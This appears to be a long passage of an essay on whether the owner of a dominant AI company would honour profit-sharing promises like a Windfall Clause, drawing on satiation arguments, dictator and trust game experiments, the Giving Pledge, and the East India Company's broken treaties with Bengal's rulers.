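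The Windfall Clause is harder to keep than a constant share, because its rate rises with profits. Under the illustrative brackets, a firm with profits of 0.5% of world output would owe 0.8% of them, which would lower its owner's utility by 0.008 units if that utility is logarithmic in yearly profit. The firm that earned $11 trillion would owe 18%, and its owner would lose about 0.2 units. If profits reached 20% of world output, the firm would owe 34%, and the owner would lose 0.42 units. The public has good reasons to want a larger share from a larger firm, but the rising rate makes satiation a weaker reason to expect payment when the sums are largest.

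Fixed promises look much better. L Rudolf L, a writer whose work became part of *The Intelligence Curse*, calculated how much American billionaires' wealth would have to grow for 1% of it to pay for a $500,000 gift to every person on Earth. It would have to double 16 times, growing roughly 70,000-fold. That would take 16 years if it doubled every year, or almost five centuries at the pace of recent economic history, about one doubling every 30 years.

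Rudolf measures this wealth by how much of what people need it could buy. A fortune in data centres that grew 70,000-fold would not pay for the gift if housing had become 70,000 times more expensive. Scott Alexander, in *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World Than The End Of Capitalism*, expects land on Earth to become far more valuable as humanity expands, because nobody can make more of it. Food and medicine might cost an owner almost nothing to give away, while homes near people's families remained expensive.

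The 1% could come from every billionaire or from a generous few. *Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?*, another forum post, argues that if a handful of people controlled almost all labour, only some of them would need to care a little about everyone else. One commenter replied that people also have an urge to dominate others, which is often stronger than their altruism. A generous owner would be little help to people who lived under a cruel one and couldn't leave.

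### Wants that do not run out

Most people want things for themselves and also care somewhat about others. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) argues that as people become extremely rich, the value they place on another dollar for themselves falls quickly, while the value they place on another dollar for others may fall slowly or not at all. Suppose an owner has logarithmic utility from her own spending and gains 0.001 units of utility from each dollar she gives away. She keeps the first $1,000, because up to that point she values spending another dollar on herself more than giving it away, and she gives away the rest. With a fortune of $100 she gives nothing, and with $1 million she gives $999,000.

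The calculation would also work for any other want that can never be fully satisfied. Forethought's examples are someone who wants to own more and more galaxies as collector's items, or who wants ever more shrines to his own image. Someone else might want 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000. If an owner has even one want like this, great wealth makes it more important, because all the wealth left over after his ordinary wants are met goes to it.

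Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal for whether we get a good future* considers an owner with $100 trillion. He enjoys ordinary comforts, but each extra dollar spent on them adds less. He also wants simulated copies of himself, and his desire for these never weakens. He cares slightly about flourishing civilizations too, but he values a dollar spent on them only a five-billionth as much as a dollar spent on copies. With the example's utility function, he spends $400 on comforts, nothing on civilizations and the rest on copies. He isn't malicious and does care about others, but he always prefers to spend the next dollar on himself.

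**Rank** is a less exotic reason to hoard. An owner with $10 trillion whose rival has $9.5 trillion stays ahead after giving away $10 billion, but falls behind if he gives away 10%. An owner who cares about rank might therefore break a promise to share 10% of his wealth if his rival had made no such promise, yet accept a 10% tax on both of them because it would leave their order unchanged.

**Security** can also depend on how an owner compares with his rivals. He might never feel that he had enough, because a rival could always build a better weapon. This want would fade if the rivals disappeared, as Herd assumes, but the owner might try to get rid of them himself. A promise to share AI technology, or to let another country inspect the firm's data centres, would look dangerous to him however rich he was.

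An **ideological project** might be the hardest to satisfy, and the owner's altruism could make it harder. Suppose she believes that filling the galaxy with happy people is the best thing anyone can do. Every dollar that a Windfall Clause sends to its distributor would then be taken from a cause she considers better. She could feel morally obliged not to pay, even though she wants to buy nothing for herself. A rich altruist will give almost everything away, according to Forethought's calculation, but she chooses the cause, and it need not be the one the firm promised to support.

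For **claims in space**, Alexander compares the world's 3,000 billionaires with the galaxy's 400 billion stars, or more than 130 million stars each. Nobody needs that many for comfort, and Herd asks how many galaxies one person could enjoy alone. This is persuasive if the owner wants the stars for enjoyment, but the collector and the missionary want them for other reasons. Herd also leaves room for a very unequal division, because he argues that the owner would not need to mistreat people to take their resources, unless denying them equal shares of the galaxies counts as mistreatment. If the firm had signed a contract to share its profits from space, denying people that share would breach it.

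The desire for control makes promises to submit much harder to keep than promises to pay. An owner can't always give up just a little control, because a board with the power to dismiss him can take all of it away in an afternoon.

Many owners may not feel any of these wants strongly. Forethought notes that people today often behave as if they give away a fixed fraction of their resources, however much good each dollar would do. An owner who always gave away 5% would cover any promise of a fixed sum once he was rich enough, but 5% is far less than the 18% that the $11 trillion firm would owe.

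### Does secure power improve people?

Herd answers these examples by arguing that people change. An owner may begin with a passion for shrines, but he will have centuries to think about it. Herd rejects the saying that power corrupts. He accepts that power and corruption have gone together throughout history, but he blames the struggle to win and keep power. Once a person's position is completely safe, Herd argues, defensive and competitive instincts lose their purpose, and "secure power probably purifies" the person who holds it.

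Honest criticism would help prompt the owner to reflect. People will call him a tyrant and a buffoon, and he will be curious enough to ask his superintelligence whether they have a point. Human courtiers flatter a ruler because they want something from him, but a highly capable AI would probably flatter him only if he asked it to, so he would know when its praise was flattery. Herd thinks most people who reflected like this for long enough would come to want freedom and well-being for everyone, while reserving a lot of resources for their own projects.

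He accepts that the powerful are somewhat worse than average to begin with. Davidson gives this more weight in Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, arguing that a person who has decided to seize power is likely to be less moral than average. This applies less to a founder who became dominant by selling good products, though that founder would also have had to beat many ambitious people. Even good character may not be enough. In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, the writer says he once hoped that good people would be the first to build AGI, but now expects the situation to be so chaotic that even they would be tempted to abuse their power.

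The argument's reliance on an honest adviser is another weak point. According to cousin_it, rulers have always wanted yes-men and would not accept an AI that second-guessed them. Forethought observes that politicians pick advisers who share their outlook, then ask them how to carry it out rather than whether it is wrong. An owner could do the same with a superintelligence that never lies. If he asks only how to build more shrines, its accurate answers will help him build them. Herd concedes in a footnote that leaders tend to avoid people who raise painful questions, and so could ask their AI for flattery.

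Comfort might also remove the reason to reflect. Many people re-examine their lives after a failure or a loss, and an owner who gets everything he asks for may have neither. Forethought doubts that most people want to act on what they would believe after endless reflection, and suspects that many would find their wiser future self alien. Even if people did reflect, they might reach very different conclusions, because they would start from different values and accept different arguments.

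No past ruler has had both perfect security and a truthful superintelligence, so history cannot settle whether an owner with both would hoard. Herd uses this to discount the bad record of dictators, but it also means no past case confirms his own theory. One reader compared the essay's argument to the excuse that real dictatorship has never been tried. Laboratory studies of power and giving have the same limitation, because no participant has been beyond punishment.

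Even if Herd is right, the owner could improve too late for people who are owed money, since whether they get paid depends on what the owner is like when the payment is due. Herd allows that everyone might have to celebrate the ruler's personal holiday for a decade or a millennium before the ruler grew out of it.

### Shareholders and managers

In all these arguments, the satisfied owner is one person. Suppose each person needs $50 million to have all they want. A single owner with $1 trillion would need only a tiny fraction of it. If a million shareholders split the $1 trillion equally, each would have $1 million, and none would be satisfied. Forethought makes the general point that one person's private wants take less to satisfy than those of many people combined, which can leave more for everyone else.

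OpenAI once capped its investors' returns at 100 times their money, with any further profit going to its nonprofit arm. Alexander quotes an unnamed investor who reported a lot of talk about removing the cap. This suggests that people who invest in AI companies expect to want more even after a hundredfold return, but it is weak evidence about a dominant firm, since the investors had not yet received anything close to that much.

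Voting could reverse the result, though. A shareholder who gives away a dollar on her own adds only a dollar to the cause, but if she votes for the company to give and the vote passes, she loses the same dollar and all the other shareholders give too. Forethought shows how much this can matter by dividing the $100 trillion from the earlier example among 10 billion people with the same preferences.

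| Who decides | Comforts | Private projects | Civilizations everyone values |
|---|---|---|---|
| One owner | $400 | Almost $100 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion people, separately | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion people, together | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

Acting together, each person gives up one copy of himself and gets 10 billion times as much of the shared good as his own contribution would provide. He comes out ahead even though he values that good only a five-billionth as much as a copy of himself. A company with a million shareholders who had these preferences would be far too small for this to work, but the bargain would work easily if they cared a thousandth as much about the shared good as about their own projects. Forethought also finds that under some other assumptions a single owner would give more than the group.

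Shareholders rarely vote on whether a company pays a debt. Directors and managers decide, and their duty to the company may lead them to look for a lawful way out of paying even if they personally have all the money they want. That duty also requires them to keep the company within the law, so it should discourage open defiance as long as they answer to a court.

Herd thinks a small, cooperative group would be safer than one ruler, because averaging its members' wishes would dilute those of an exceptionally cruel member. A company's board might provide this protection if it worked as intended and the chief executive had not already taken control of it.

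### Generous but unaccountable

An owner could feed, house and heal everyone on Earth and still refuse to keep a single promise. Suppose one of his factories poisons a river, and a court orders him to close it and pay the people downstream. He ignores the order and instead moves them all to better houses and gives each of them ten times what the judge awarded. They are richer than if he had obeyed, but he alone decided that they had been harmed, what would make up for it and whether the factory could keep running. If he poisons another village's river, the people there have no way to make him compensate them.

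People who have a right to a payment can plan around it, borrow against it and complain if it doesn't come, while people who depend on gifts have to stay in the giver's favour. *By strong default ASI will end liberal democracy* makes this point about political rights, which would survive only "by the grace of whoever controls ASI". The commenter who raised the urge to dominate also thinks comfort without power would be short-lived, because those at the bottom couldn't protect it.

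Herd expects much kindness from a secure ruler, but thinks such a ruler would be unlikely to commit to a future path, because that would mean giving up freedom. He also believes that most rulers would allow free speech, since controlling people's thoughts seems obviously evil. Citizens could then criticize the owner but couldn't remove him. If Herd is right, agreements that limit the owner's power have to be in force before the owner is secure.

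### No reason to obey

Satiation can also discourage obedience. An owner who lacks nothing gains little by breaking a promise, but he may gain nothing by keeping it, and then even a tiny saving is a reason not to pay. In the logarithmic example, an owner of 10,000 who withholds a fixed payment of 10 gains only 0.001 units of utility.

He therefore needs some positive motive, though a weak one might do. Suppose he would feel 0.01 units of shame at breaking his word. He would pay the fixed sum, because the shame is ten times worse than the cost, but he would not pay a promised 10%, which costs him 0.105 units. The reader who mocked Herd's theory of dictatorship thought that many powerful people lack even this much conscience, since they have harmed others for gains far smaller than the damage. Herd replied that most of them have more empathy than sadism, and that this would be enough once they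 no longer profited from doing harm.

The inconvenience of obeying the law would vary in the same way. A superintelligence could do all the paperwork, and a firm with almost unlimited resources could easily afford cleaner factories and safer products. But being richer would not make it easier for the owner to accept an order to abandon his favourite project, hand over his AI or break up his company.

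## Experiments and giving records: what people do with wealth and power

For decades, economists and psychologists have measured how generous and honest people are when nothing forces them to be, mostly by giving them small amounts of money and watching what they do with it. The results are better evidence about ordinary people than about anyone who controls an economy. Billionaires who have publicly promised to give away half their wealth are more like the owner of a dominant firm, though they still have rivals and have to obey the courts.

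### Sharing with someone who can't object

In a dictator game, a researcher gives one person some money, perhaps $10, and asks how much she wants to pass on to a stranger, who has to accept her decision. The first player gains nothing by sharing, so a purely selfish player would keep it all.

Most players share something. In 2011 Christoph Engel combined the results of earlier dictator games and found that players gave away 28.3% on average, while 36% of them gave nothing. Larney, Rotella and Barclay (2019), in *Stake size effects in Ultimatum Game and Dictator Game offers*, compare this with the ultimatum game, in which the stranger can reject the offer and leave both players with nothing. Players in industrialized countries offer 40% to 50% on average in that game, so a recipient who loses the power to refuse can expect roughly a third less. The argument from lost enforcement predicts such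 a drop, but players must have some other motive for what they still give.

People who depend on a single owner can't count on getting the average amount. If the owner of a dominant firm behaved like a randomly chosen player, the public would have a more than one-in-three chance of getting nothing.

The owner might also be less generous than the players, who usually receive their money as a gift. Larney and colleagues cite experiments in which people who had earned the money gave less of it away, and a founder would probably feel he had earned his fortune. They also cite bargaining experiments in which people offered less when the other player didn't know how much there was to divide. Outsiders might similarly struggle to check a dominant firm's profits.

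*Dictator games*, an entry in FORRT's catalogue of replications, lists a 2014 reanalysis by Zhang and Ortmann that confirmed most of Engel's findings. The exception was games in which players could also take money from the stranger. Engel had found that this option made no significant difference, but Zhang and Ortmann found that players who had it gave less. Those players may have compared their choice with the worst thing they could have done. The leaders of a firm that could seize people's land might likewise feel generous for leaving it alone and pay the owners nothing.

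### Larger sums

Players of dictator games give away a smaller share when the sum is larger, at least with the sums that researchers can afford. If people's wants were quickly satisfied, they would give away a larger share, as in Forethought's calculation, where the owner keeps the first $1,000 and gives away the rest.

Larney and colleagues combined 18 comparisons of low-stakes and high-stakes dictator games. Players gave a smaller share when the stakes were high, but the difference was 0.145 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.022 to 0.269), which is small compared with how much players differ from one another. In 13 comparisons of ultimatum games, the difference was almost zero.

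The typical high stake in these dictator games was only $20. Larney and colleagues estimate that the difference in giving would rise to 0.44 standard deviations if one stake were 100 times the other. Few experiments have tested a range that wide, and their results conflict. In Bangladesh, researchers had players divide either one day's wages or 100 days' wages. Players who were asked how much to give were far less generous with the larger sum. When the researchers described the choice as taking from the other player's money, the size of the sum made almost no difference. Only 45 people played each version.

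*Hyper-altruistic behavior vanishes with high stakes* (Brañas-Garza, Jorrat and colleagues, 2021) reports a larger experiment with students at a Spanish university. Before learning whether they had won a cash prize in a lottery, the students chose what percentage of it they would give to charity.

| Prize | Students | Average donation | Share of the prize | Students who gave nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
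| €5 | 177 | €2.40 | 48% | 21% |
| €100 | 168 | €26.19 | 26% | 35% |
| €1,000 | 171 | €219.88 | 22% | 18% |

Students in the €1,000 group gave about €194 more than those in the €100 group, which is 22% of the extra €900. They kept most of the extra money for themselves, which isn't surprising, because €1,000 is about a month's pay for a young worker in Spain and too little to satisfy anyone's wants. The experiment is therefore evidence against satiation only for people who are far from satiated. Giving everything away was common with €5, but only 2% of students did it with €1,000.

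The comparison between the prizes is flawed because the researchers ran the €100 version online during the first week of Spain's Covid lockdown and the other two in classrooms. They have no explanation for the high proportion of students in the €100 version who gave nothing.

Much like a firm signing a Windfall Clause, these students promised a share of money they might never receive. But they couldn't change their minds after winning, because the organizers made sure that the winners paid. The experiment therefore measured only how much people will promise.

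In a larger test, two wealthy donors gave $10,000 to each of 200 people in seven countries, including Indonesia, Kenya and the United States. *Are People Generous When the Financial Stakes Are High?* reports that the recipients spent an average of more than $6,400 on purchases that benefited others. That looks much more generous than the students were, but these purchases could include help for friends and family. Donations to charity averaged nearly $1,700, or 17% of the $10,000. The recipients had also just benefited from a stranger's generosity, which may have encouraged them to pass some of the money on.

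Whether a sum seems large also depends on what people compare it with. At the end of the British television show *Golden Balls*, two contestants each chose whether to split a jackpot, which averaged over $20,000, or try to steal it. Contestants cooperated surprisingly often over amounts that most people would consider a lot of money but that looked tiny by the show's standards. This gives some support to the argument from satiation in cases where the firm has promised a fixed sum.

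What founders say today about sharing a fortune they don't yet have is an unreliable guide to what they would do with it. *Paying £1(£5) or nothing in dictator games* (2026) describes an online experiment in which 1,195 people divided either a real £1 or an imaginary one. Choices about imaginary money clustered around an equal split, while choices about real money varied more. The same thing happened when the researchers raised the amount to £5.

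### Promises that are safe to break

In a trust game, one player can leave money in the hands of another, who then decides whether to share the proceeds or keep them. The first player cannot punish the second for keeping them. Charness and Dufwenberg (2006), in *Promises and Partnership*, let players send each other messages beforehand and found that promises increased cooperation. They explain that people feel guilty when they fall short of what others expect of them, and a promise raises those expectations.

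The players might have worried about what the researchers would think of them. To test this, *Comment on "Promises and Partnership"* repeated the experiment under a double-blind procedure designed to stop the researchers from linking choices to individual players. The results were statistically indistinguishable from the originals. This is the best laboratory evidence that some people keep a promise even when breaking it would not harm them or their reputation.

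The players were anonymous only during the experiment, though. They had grown up among people who could punish them for cheating, and they went back to those people afterwards. Honesty learned that way might last through an hour in a laboratory but fade over decades in an owner whom nobody could punish, and no experiment has run long enough to test this.

In *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?*, Vanberg (2008) tested whether people keep promises because they would feel guilty about disappointing others' expectations. In his experiment, some players made a promise to one person but were then paired with someone who had received a promise from another player. This new partner had just as much reason to expect cooperation. If people mainly dislike disappointing others, they should have treated this partner as well as someone they had made a promise to. They treated this partner worse, and Vanberg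 concluded that people care about keeping their own word. Later experiments suggest that expectations matter too, but only when the person deciding made the promise and still faces the person who received it.

This is a problem for anyone holding an old contract with a dominant firm. The chief executive who signed it might feel bound by it, but her successor would not be breaking his own promise if the firm didn't pay. Leike's worry that new managers would feel no loyalty to a Windfall Clause therefore has some experimental support, although a successor who publicly reaffirmed the promise might come to see it as his own.

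The two explanations also make different predictions about a firm that everyone expects to cheat. If guilt depends on what others expect, an owner would feel less of it once the public stopped expecting to be paid, so widespread cynicism about the promise could make him less likely to keep it. An owner who simply disliked breaking his word would pay even if no one expected him to.

The form of a promise also matters. In *Broken Promises* (2008), Charness and Dufwenberg replaced free-form messages with one standard promise that players could send or withhold. Players who sent it behaved much like players who had no way to send messages. A contract drafted by lawyers may be closer to the standard promise than to a personal assurance. It makes up for this by being enforceable, but it would lose that advantage against a dominant firm.

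### Leaders with more power

Dictator games give everyone the same amount of power, so they can't show how people change when they get more. To test for such changes, researchers asked participants how a leader ought to behave, then made some of them leaders and had them divide money between themselves and their followers. Some of the options paid the leader more but left the group with less in total. The researchers varied a leader's power by changing the number of followers and the number of options, and they often reminded leaders what the group had said about proper behaviour. About half of the leaders with little power kept to the norms they had helped to set, compared with 19% of those with more power, according to Hot Air's *Does testosterone make people greedy?* (2014).

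The first study had 478 participants. A second, with 240 participants, followed leaders over time. Honest people behaved better at first, but their honesty did not protect them from the effect of power. Selfish behaviour was most common among powerful leaders with high testosterone.

These leaders resemble a company that helps to write the rules for its industry, grows powerful and then ignores those rules. The result supports the argument from lost enforcement and counts against Herd's claim that secure power improves people, though the leaders held power only briefly. The experiment doesn't test satiation, because the leaders still wanted the money. Part of the effect may also come from opportunity, since a leader with more options has more ways to cheat. That would apply to a dominant firm too, which would have far more opportunities than any leader in a laboratory.

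Hot Air quotes Vanessa Bohns, a professor at Cornell, who thinks that power makes people less inhibited rather than corrupt. If she is right, power would also free a generous owner to be more generous, and how owners used their power would depend a lot on what they were like beforehand.

Evidence on whether wealth itself makes people behave worse is less reliable. Piff and colleagues reported in 2012 that people of higher social class were more likely to behave unethically. In their best-known observation, drivers of expensive cars cut off other road users more often. Other researchers have since failed to replicate parts of this work, so it only weakly supports claims about rich people in general, let alone about the owner of a dominant firm.

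PsyPost reports that more recent work by the sociologist Andreas Tutic found people of higher status to be more generous with their money but more selfish with their time. Tutic points out that most earlier studies asked people to share money, which reminds the rich of a social duty to help the poor. The pattern also fits the argument from satiation, since people give most readily what they have plenty of, and the rich have more money than others but not more time.

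### The Giving Pledge

Very few people have been rich enough to test the argument from satiation properly, but some of them have made a promise that resembles a Windfall Clause. In August 2010 Bill Gates and Warren Buffett announced the Giving Pledge, a legally unenforceable promise to give at least half of one's wealth to charity during life or at death. Capital Research Center's *A report on the Giving Pledge* (2025) counts 256 individuals, couples and families who have signed.

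Collins, DeVaan and colleagues (2025) wrote *The Giving Pledge at 15* for the Institute for Policy Studies, a progressive think tank generally critical of policies that favour the very rich. They found that among the 57 Americans who signed the pledge in 2010, only one living couple, John and Laura Arnold, had given away half their wealth. The Arnolds had given about $4.76 billion and had about $2.92 billion left, according to The Wealth Advisor, so they had given away 62% of the total.

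The other living signers haven't broken their promise, because they can still keep it in their wills. Those who have died are a better test. Only eight of those 22 (36%) had fulfilled the pledge, according to the institute's figures in Fortune (2025), though they had volunteered to sign and were probably more willing to give than other billionaires. The group is small, and gifts can be hard to trace. Even so, satiation should be strongest when a billionaire is writing a will, so the shortfall suggests that wants such as providing for a family can persist after the owner has no further use for the money.

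Meanwhile, most of the original signers have become much richer. Thirty-two of the 57 are still billionaires, and the Institute for Policy Studies calculates that their combined wealth has risen 283% since they signed, or 166% after inflation, to $908 billion. These figures leave out signers who are no longer billionaires, including any who gave most of their money away, so they exaggerate how much the whole group has gained. Collins told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that the signers' fortunes were growing faster than they were giving the money away, but did not blame them for this.

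Growth also makes early gifts look smaller. Suppose a signer kept his promise on the day he signed, in 2010, by giving away half of his $2 billion. If the other half then grew by 283%, he would now have $3.83 billion. His gift would be only about a fifth of the two sums combined, so by today's count he would be far short of his promise.

A dominant firm would have the same problem in a more extreme form. If an owner's fortune tripled every year and he gave away 10% of it each December, his gifts would always total less than 15% of everything he had given and kept. To reach half in the long run, he would have to give away a third of his fortune every year. The Giving Pledge sets no date for giving, so a rich person can easily delay. Under a Windfall Clause, the firm would owe a payment each year, so its owner couldn't put off the whole sum until he died.

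George Soros never signed the Giving Pledge but has given more than $32 billion to philanthropy since 1984, which Fortune (2026), citing Forbes, puts at 76% of his net worth. Warren Buffett, who helped to found the pledge, has given more than $60 billion, or 30% of his net worth. Both men show that an owner with far more than he can spend may give away billions voluntarily, as the argument from satiation predicts. Soros gave the larger share without signing, so a signature seems a poor guide to who will give.

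The donors also often kept a say in where the money went after they no longer owned it. Most of the signers' donations went to private foundations and donor-advised funds rather than directly to working charities, according to Fortune's 2025 coverage of the institute's report. A donor-advised fund is an account from which a donor recommends grants later, and a family can run its own foundation for generations. A Windfall Clause would require the firm to let an independent distributor decide where the money goes, and most of the pledge's signers have not yet given up that much control.

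## History: what dominant companies did with their charters, treaties and laws

The English East India Company, founded in London in 1600, had its own army and eventually ruled much of India. After 1765 it collected Bengal's taxes, controlled the province's defence and took over most of its foreign trade. This makes it one of the closest historical parallels to a dominant firm, and a closer one than the billionaires who signed the Giving Pledge, who have always had to obey the courts. In Britain, however, the company remained under a much stronger state. It made promises in both places during the same years, so we can roughly compare how it treated people who could punish it with how it treated people who couldn't.

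*The Corporation That Changed the World* (Robins, 2012) tells the East India Company's history as a warning about corporate power. Robins is a harsh critic, but he often quotes the Company's own letters, and some of the most damaging evidence comes from its officials.

### From trading by permission to ruling

Elizabeth I's charter gave the East India Company the sole right to trade between England and Asia for 15 years. Later rulers renewed this monopoly, but they could also withdraw it. Parliament investigated the Company for corruption in 1695 and gave the monopoly to a new rival in 1698. The two companies finished merging in 1709.

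The East India Company at first needed the Mughal emperor's permission to trade in India. It went to war with his empire in 1686 and lost. In 1717 a later emperor gave it generous privileges, including passes that let its goods cross Bengal free of duty. Its executives also used these passes for their own private trade, which cost Bengal's ruler, the nawab, a good deal of revenue.

By the 1750s the empire was much weaker. In February 1757 the Company signed a treaty with the nawab, promising to carry on its business as before. Its commanders added that the English would stay at peace with him as long as he kept his side of the agreement. In June the Company's army overthrew him at the Battle of Plassey. The British accused him of breaking the treaty by dealing with the French, but they had also been plotting with one of his generals, whom they made nawab in his place.

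Mir Kasim, whom the Company installed as nawab in 1760, tried to stop the executives' evasion by abolishing customs duties inside Bengal for everyone, so that the passes no longer gave the English an advantage. He was acting within his powers and had not taken away the Company's privilege, but the Company went to war and replaced him. In 1765 the second nawab after him signed a treaty confirming that the English could trade free of duty, except for 2.5% on salt.

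### What the Company promised the emperor and the nawab

The Company defeated the emperor Shah Alam II in 1764, and on 12 August 1765 he gave it the right to collect the taxes of Bengal, Bihar and Orissa. Aitchison's *A Collection of Treaties, Engagements, and Sunnuds* prints the documents. The emperor's grant was to last "from generation to generation, for ever and ever". In return he would receive 2.6 million rupees a year, about £325,000, and the Company guaranteed the payment. A second agreement, a week later, set monthly instalments and allowed a reduction only if a foreign enemy invaded Bengal.

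The Company could afford the tribute. Robert Clive, who negotiated it for the Company, expected to collect 25 million rupees a year and have 12 million left after all expenses. The actual surplus was smaller, but Robins estimates that it still totalled £4 million over the next six years.

The nawab remained Bengal's ruler in name. He gave up the tax revenue in exchange for a fixed allowance, which the Company reduced three times in seven years.

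| Year | Nawab | Yearly allowance, in rupees | How the Company changed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1765 | Najim-ud-Daula | 5.39 million | First agreement |
| 1766 | His brother, aged 16 | 4.19 million | New treaty when he succeeded |
| 1770 | Another brother | 3.18 million | New treaty, to be kept "for ever" |
| 1772 | The same brother | 1.6 million | Reduction without a new treaty |

The Company renegotiated the nawab's allowance down in 1766 and 1770 with young men who owed it their thrones. In 1772 it simply paid half of what it had promised two years earlier. It then kept to the lower figure, and the British were still paying 1.6 million rupees a year when a revised edition of Aitchison appeared in 1876. A small allowance was a cheap way to keep a nawab in place, and the Company benefited from keeping the old rulers. Local officials went on collecting taxes in the rulers' names, and when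 British law was inconvenient, the Company could claim to be acting as the emperor's agent, with powers that no English charter would have given it.

Warren Hastings, who became governor of Bengal in 1772, stopped paying the Company's tribute to the emperor, Shah Alam. The emperor had left the Company's protection and returned to Delhi with the help of the Marathas, a rival Indian power, and Hastings argued that the tribute would now support the Company's enemies. In 1773 Hastings also sold the ruler of Awadh two districts that the Company had given the emperor. The price was 5 million rupees, almost two years' tribute.

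Hastings had a real strategic worry, but the agreement did not say where the emperor, Shah Alam, had to live or who his allies could be. The Company kept the right to collect taxes after it stopped paying the emperor for it. Shah Alam could not take Bengal back, and no court could hear his claim. Edmund Burke, a member of Parliament, later included the treatment of the emperor in his charges against Hastings.

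### Who decided what the Company did

The Company's directors often disapproved of what their employees did in India but struggled to stop it. News of the 1765 grant took eight months to reach London. In 1764 the shareholders banned employees from accepting presents, which were often bribes. The next year the Company's council in Calcutta ignored the ban and took £114,000 in gifts when a new nawab came to the throne. In 1766 the directors ordered senior employees to give up a private monopoly of Bengal's trade in salt, tobacco and betel nut, but the monopoly lasted until September 1768.

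Promises to weaker people were even harder to enforce. After Plassey, the Company forced many Bengali weavers to sell only to its agents, who by one estimate paid 15% to 40% less than the market price. In 1767 a group of weavers took a petition to the authorities in Calcutta, who agreed to pay more for their cloth. The Company's local representative ignored the order and threatened to have the weavers arrested if they complained again.

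The leaders of a dominant AGI company might not struggle to control distant employees, because AI workers could carry out their instructions exactly. This would help the people to whom the leaders wanted to keep a promise, but the leaders could no longer blame employees for breaking it.

The Company's shareholders were an unreliable check too. Each had one vote, however many shares he owned, so in 1763 Clive split his shares among more than 220 nominal shareholders to try to win a dispute about his income. His opponent, the Company's chairman, created another 160. Clive lost that vote but won control the following year. An ambitious chief executive might evade a voting rule the same way today.

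Clive's career is also poor evidence for the argument from satiation. He made £234,000 from the overthrow of the nawab in 1757 and became, at 33, one of the richest men in England. Eight years later, before news of the tax grant reached London, he urged his agents to buy Company shares. He also earned £21,000 from the salt monopoly in its first year. When Parliament questioned him about his fortune, he said he was astonished at his own moderation. But he lived among aristocrats and had political ambitions, so he may have been pursuing rank more than comfort.

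### The famine of 1769–70

The people of Bengal had no contract with the Company. The rains failed for six months from August 1769, and by the new year the drought was turning into famine. Hastings later estimated that 10 million people died, perhaps a third of the population. The historian Rajat Datta has since argued that the number was about 1.2 million.

Mughal rulers had usually responded to famine by lowering taxes, banning food exports, controlling prices and giving food away. The Company provided 90,000 rupees in relief, about 0.5% of a year's revenue, and kept collecting taxes. In February 1771 its Calcutta council told London that it had increased revenue despite the deaths. Hastings admitted the following year that officials had used violence to keep collections up. Some executives bought up rice and sold it at famine prices. A rupee bought 120 seers of rice (about 240 pounds)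 at the start of the famine and only three seers at its worst.

The Company needed living taxpayers, so an encompassing interest should have led it to lower their taxes until they recovered. But most executives hoped to go home rich within a few years, and shareholders could sell whenever they liked, so the long-term losses from ruining Bengal would fall mainly on their successors. By the end of the 1760s the directors had begun to doubt that taxing Bengal was a better business than trading with it.

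This is a warning for a firm run by managers with short careers, though a single owner who expected to keep the firm for centuries would have more reason to be patient. The Company was responsible for how it prepared for and responded to the shortage, though not for the drought itself.

### The money promised to the Treasury

The British government wanted part of Bengal's taxes too. In 1767, after long bargaining, the Company agreed to pay the Treasury £400,000 a year, and Parliament limited its dividend to 10%. In 1769 the shareholders won permission to raise the dividend to 12.5% if the payments continued. They raised it in steps during the famine and reached the maximum in March 1771. On capital of about £3.2 million, that dividend came to about £400,000 a year, roughly what the Treasury was receiving.

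The Company couldn't afford both. In 1770–71 it spent £3.21 million in Bengal on its army and its trade, 50% more than its revenue there. It had also borrowed from its own executives in India, who had grown rich on private trade and plunder and expected repayment in London. *The Regulating Act for India, 1773*, an online history, attributes the Company's missed payments to lost tea sales in America. A European banking crisis in June 1772 made borrowing harder. That summer the Company owed more than £1.5 million on bills from India, £300,000 to the Bank of England and nearly £1 million in unpaid taxes. In August its directors secretly told the government that they needed at least another £1 million.

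The East India Company could ignore an emperor, but it had to ask Parliament for help. In 1773 Parliament lent it £1.4 million and, until the loan was repaid, limited its dividend to 6% and suspended its yearly payment to the government. Parliament also passed the Tea Act to help the Company sell its unsold tea in America. In exchange for the loan, the Company had to recognize the British state's ultimate authority over its Indian territory, according to UK Parliament's *Parliament and the East India Company*. In 1781 Parliament settled its claims on Bengal's revenue up to that year for a single payment of £400,000. The Company couldn't pay that on time either, and Parliament repeatedly extended the deadline.

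The Company did not pay the emperor or the Treasury all the money it had promised. The emperor also lost two districts, but Parliament used the default to gain power over the Company.

### How Parliament took control

Parliament needed 85 years, from its first major law in 1773, to remove the Company from government entirely.

| Year | What Parliament did |
|---|---|
| 1773 | Created a governor-general with a council of four, and a royal court in Calcutta that could try the Company's employees |
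| 1784 | Created a Board of Control, appointed by the government, to supervise the directors |
| 1813 | Renewed the charter but ended the Company's monopoly of trade with India |
| 1833 | Ended all the Company's trading, but left it governing India |
| 1858 | Gave the government of India to the Crown |

In the first law, usually called the Regulating Act, Parliament began by admitting that the powers in the Company's charters had lacked "sufficient force and efficacy to prevent various abuses". The new court soon proved too weak as well. In one case its sheriff tried to serve a writ on a landholder in Bengal, and soldiers drove his officers away on the orders of the governor-general's council. The authorities in London did not condemn the council. In 1781 Parliament made much of the council's position legal by removing tax collection from the court's jurisdiction and protecting the governor-general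 and council from most lawsuits over their official acts.

The shareholders also defied the House of Commons. In 1782 the House passed a resolution calling for Hastings's recall, but the shareholders kept him in office, against the wishes of their own directors. A resolution of one House was not a law, so defying it was less risky than disobeying an Act of Parliament.

The India Act of 1784 gave the government much firmer control over the Company. The Board of Control could read all the Company's papers and send the directors orders that they in practice had to obey, according to *1784 India Act*, a summary of the Act's terms. The government also had the final say on the Company's senior appointments in India. The House of Commons impeached Hastings, and his trial before the House of Lords began in 1788 and ended in his acquittal in 1795.

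When Parliament ended the Company's trade in 1833, it compensated the shareholders well, guaranteeing them a dividend of 10.5% a year for 40 years, which Indian taxpayers had to pay. The Company lost its remaining power after many of its Indian soldiers rebelled in 1857. It then existed mainly to pay dividends until Parliament dissolved it in 1874.

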